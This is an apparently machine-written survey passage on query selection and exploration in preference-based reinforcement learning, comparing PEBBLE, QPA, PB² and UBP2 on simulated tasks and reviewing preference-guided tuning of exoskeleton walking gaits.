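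Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that PEBBLE wasted labels on behaviour that no longer mattered. In a small navigation task with eight labels, most of its queries were about segments that the current policy was unlikely to produce. The answers might improve the reward estimate overall, but they did little to improve the policy. An engineer can check for this without knowing any returns by calculating the probability of each labelled segment's actions under the current policy.

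QPA (Query-Policy Alignment) draws the segments for its queries at random from recent trajectories only, the last ten in most tasks. It also trains more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. The table compares average returns over five runs on DMControl, a set of simulated locomotion tasks, again with an error-free judge. The last column shows returns for an agent trained on the true reward.

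| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |

The gain on the walker is large, but on three Meta-World tasks with 2,000 or 3,000 labels, QPA's success rate was only five to seven percentage points higher than PEBBLE's, well within the spread between runs. The humanoid results show that the choice of segments can't make up for having too few labels.

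When Hu and colleagues used 20% or 50% of the labels on segments from the whole history, performance fell. This result is compatible with RUNE's if an agent should try varied behaviour but use its labels on what it is doing now. RUNE changes which behaviours the agent tries, and QPA changes which ones the judge sees. QPA still relies on its underlying algorithm, which rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly, and it did worse without that reward.

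Another small test used 100 labels from two people, both among the paper's authors. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE on the running task. The cheetah ran more naturally when trained with human labels than with the scripted judge, where it sometimes rolled over because the script rewarded only forward speed. A scripted judge can therefore give a good score to behaviour that a person would reject.

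### Collapsed diversity and newer remedies

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue that QPA explores too little. They found that a single agent tends to produce increasingly similar segments, so the labels become less informative and the agent can get stuck on a mediocre policy. They also tested a simple version of Dueling Posterior Sampling in which each agent followed its own reward network. The agents should have behaved differently wherever the reward was uncertain, but the networks became so similar that the method behaved much like QPA, which does not model uncertainty.

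This makes two of the measurements above less reliable. When neural networks make similar predictions, the sampled policies look alike and the estimated uncertainty is small, but the agreement may come from how the networks were trained rather than from the evidence. Restarts and duels against outside policies do not have this problem.

PB² trains several agents at once. The first maximises the learned reward alone. Each of the others also gets a bonus if a separate network can identify it from the states it visits, but only while its predicted return is at least a fraction α of the first agent's. If the first agent's predicted return is 100 and α is 0.8, another agent needs a predicted return of at least 80 to get the bonus. Below that, it maximises the learned reward alone.

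The threshold is meant to prevent over-exploration, but it relies on the learned reward, which is least reliable when the learner has explored too little. An agent that has found good behaviour that the learned reward underrates would lose its bonus. The threshold also depends on the overall level of the returns, which comparisons never determine. Adding 100 to both returns in the example gives 200 and 175, and the agent that failed the test now passes.

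Driss and colleagues tested PB² on DMControl and on navigation tasks with 4 to 20 labels. Their simulated judge could make mistakes when two segments had similar returns. They report that these mistakes badly hurt the single-agent methods but affected PB² considerably less, because its agents gave the judge pairs that were easier to tell apart.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses planning instead of training a population. Its agent learns to predict the environment, simulates many action sequences, and scores each one by its predicted return plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value. It takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. To choose which pairs to label, it ranks pairs from the whole history and favours those with high predicted rewards and high uncertainty. This avoids one weakness of the searches that Hu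 and colleagues criticised, which found high-reward segments only by chance.

UBP2 stops planning for uncertainty once it has used all its labels, and from then on follows an ordinary learned policy. This prevents one kind of over-exploration, since the learner gains no information about the reward by visiting states with uncertain rewards if nobody will judge them. But because the switch depends only on the label budget, it can happen while two leading policies are still close, and the learner then keeps whichever looks better.

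Nabail and colleagues report that their agent succeeds earlier than the baselines on most of their Meta-World tasks. They also prove a sublinear regret bound, but the proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian process models. The agent in the experiments uses ensembles of neural networks, and PB² found that the uncertainty estimates from such ensembles could collapse.

All these effect sizes depend on the judge. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe the B-Pref benchmark, whose simulated judges can make random errors, skip pairs or give more weight to the end of a segment. PEBBLE and an earlier deep-network method did well on it only when the judge made no errors. An error-free judge makes under-exploration less likely because it never prefers a worse policy by mistake. The tests of RUNE and QPA may therefore understate that risk.

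### People in exoskeletons

A person judging exoskeleton gaits has to walk with every gait the learner tries. Three preference-learning studies used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that moves the wearer's legs. In the first, Tucker and colleagues used CoSpar, an algorithm derived from Self-Sparring, to tune the step length of three able-bodied users. Each user did 20 trials, choosing when to end each one, and compared each gait with the one before. The users could also ask for longer or shorter steps.

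CoSpar chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, and after five trials it had narrowed the choice to a fairly small range. At the end, each user tried the gaits that CoSpar rated highest, about average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three users ranked them in the same order as CoSpar, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. The test shows that CoSpar could distinguish good gaits from bad ones, but not that it had found the best one. One user repeated the experiment with step length and duration, then with step length and width, and the rankings were again consistent with the learned model.

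The second study, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), tuned six parameters for six able-bodied users. Its algorithm, LineCoSpar, considers only gaits that lie on a random line through the one it currently rates best or that the user has already tried or suggested. Each user completed 30 trials in about an hour. Users compared each gait with the previous one, so 30 trials could give 29 answers, whereas splitting them into separate pairs would have given 15. Reusing trials reduces the number of bad walks per answer.

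The experimenters then compared each user's final gait with four random ones, without telling the user that the test had begun. The final gait won all four comparisons for four users, three for another and one for the last. The total of 20 wins out of 24 is far more than chance. If the users made no errors, this suggests that a typical final gait was better than about five-sixths of random gaits. Four comparisons are weak evidence about any one user, though. A gait better than 80% of the others would win all four 41% of the time, so a user whose final gait won every comparison may still have under-explored.

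Tucker and colleagues also showed that LineCoSpar concentrated on some gaits while still trying others, and that it visited gaits more often the higher it estimated their value to be. This is good evidence that it exploited its estimates, but not that the estimates were right, since a learner that had settled on a poor gait would show the same pattern. Differences between users don't prove failure either, because users can prefer different gaits. One user preferred gaits with more static balance and another preferred more dynamic ones, so restarts are informative only with the same person.

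Both algorithms steer away from bad gaits only as they learn which ones are bad. *ROIAL* (Region of Interest Active Learning; Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) limits the search more directly. It tries to learn a user's preferences across the whole range of acceptable gaits, not just their favourite. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that ROIAL picks trials for the information they give but avoids a region of gaits that the user should not have to try. To learn where that region lies, ROIAL also asks for *ordinal* feedback, in which the user places a gait in one of several ordered categories. Comparisons alone couldn't supply this absolute judgement.

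In an experiment with three non-disabled users and four gait parameters, ROIAL found shared and differing preferences and identified the parameters that most affected each user's feedback. If a user dislikes most long steps but would love one unusual combination of long steps and slow timing, ROIAL's restriction may prevent it from ever trying that combination.

These studies show the burden of poor trajectories on users mainly through their precautions. The users controlled each trial, the gaits in the CoSpar and LineCoSpar studies came from a library computed in advance, and the walking part of the LineCoSpar sessions lasted about an hour. Neither of those two studies added up the discomfort across trials, so neither measured regret. The CoSpar experimenters recorded how much energy the users expended, but these measurements gave no information about the users' preferences, because the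 exoskeleton does the work. None of the users had a mobility impairment, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

The studies also tested a simpler kind of learning than most of the theory describes. The learners tuned between one and six numbers, which a controller turned into a walk, rather than learning what to do in each state. The CoSpar paper leaves full preference-based reinforcement learning to future work. The results are therefore good evidence that people can guide a search in a few dozen trials, but not that a few dozen trials would be enough to learn a multi-step policy.

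### Remedies and overcorrection

Each symptom suggests a change, but taken too far, the change can cause the opposite failure or a new one.

| Symptom | Remedy | Risk of overcorrecting |
|---|---|---|
| Poor policies keep running after the leading ones are clearly better | Shrink the confidence radius or let the exploration bonus decay faster | A few unlucky votes eliminate the best policy |
| The judge labels behaviour that the current policy no longer produces | Ask about recent trajectories | The pairs become nearly identical and teach little |
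| Sampled policies look alike while the leading candidates remain uncertain | Add noise, or train a varied population | More bad runs, and labels spent on irrelevant differences |
| Restarts end in policies of different quality | Run their final policies against each other before choosing | Many labels go to policies that are almost equally good |
| Users often stop trials early because of discomfort | Exclude the gaits they dislike | The best gait may lie in the excluded region |

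Hu and colleagues saw signs of the second risk in their own method. Reducing the store of recent trajectories from ten to five did not always help, and they suggest this is because segments from such a small store are too similar. With 50 trajectories, the method lost its advantage on the running quadruped, probably because many segments came from old policies. The best size depends on how quickly the policy changes, so a value that works early in a run may be wrong later.

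For restarts, how long to keep collecting labels depends on the gap between the policies and how long the chosen one will be used. The engineer can stop and take either policy once further labels would cost more than the largest plausible loss from choosing the wrong one.
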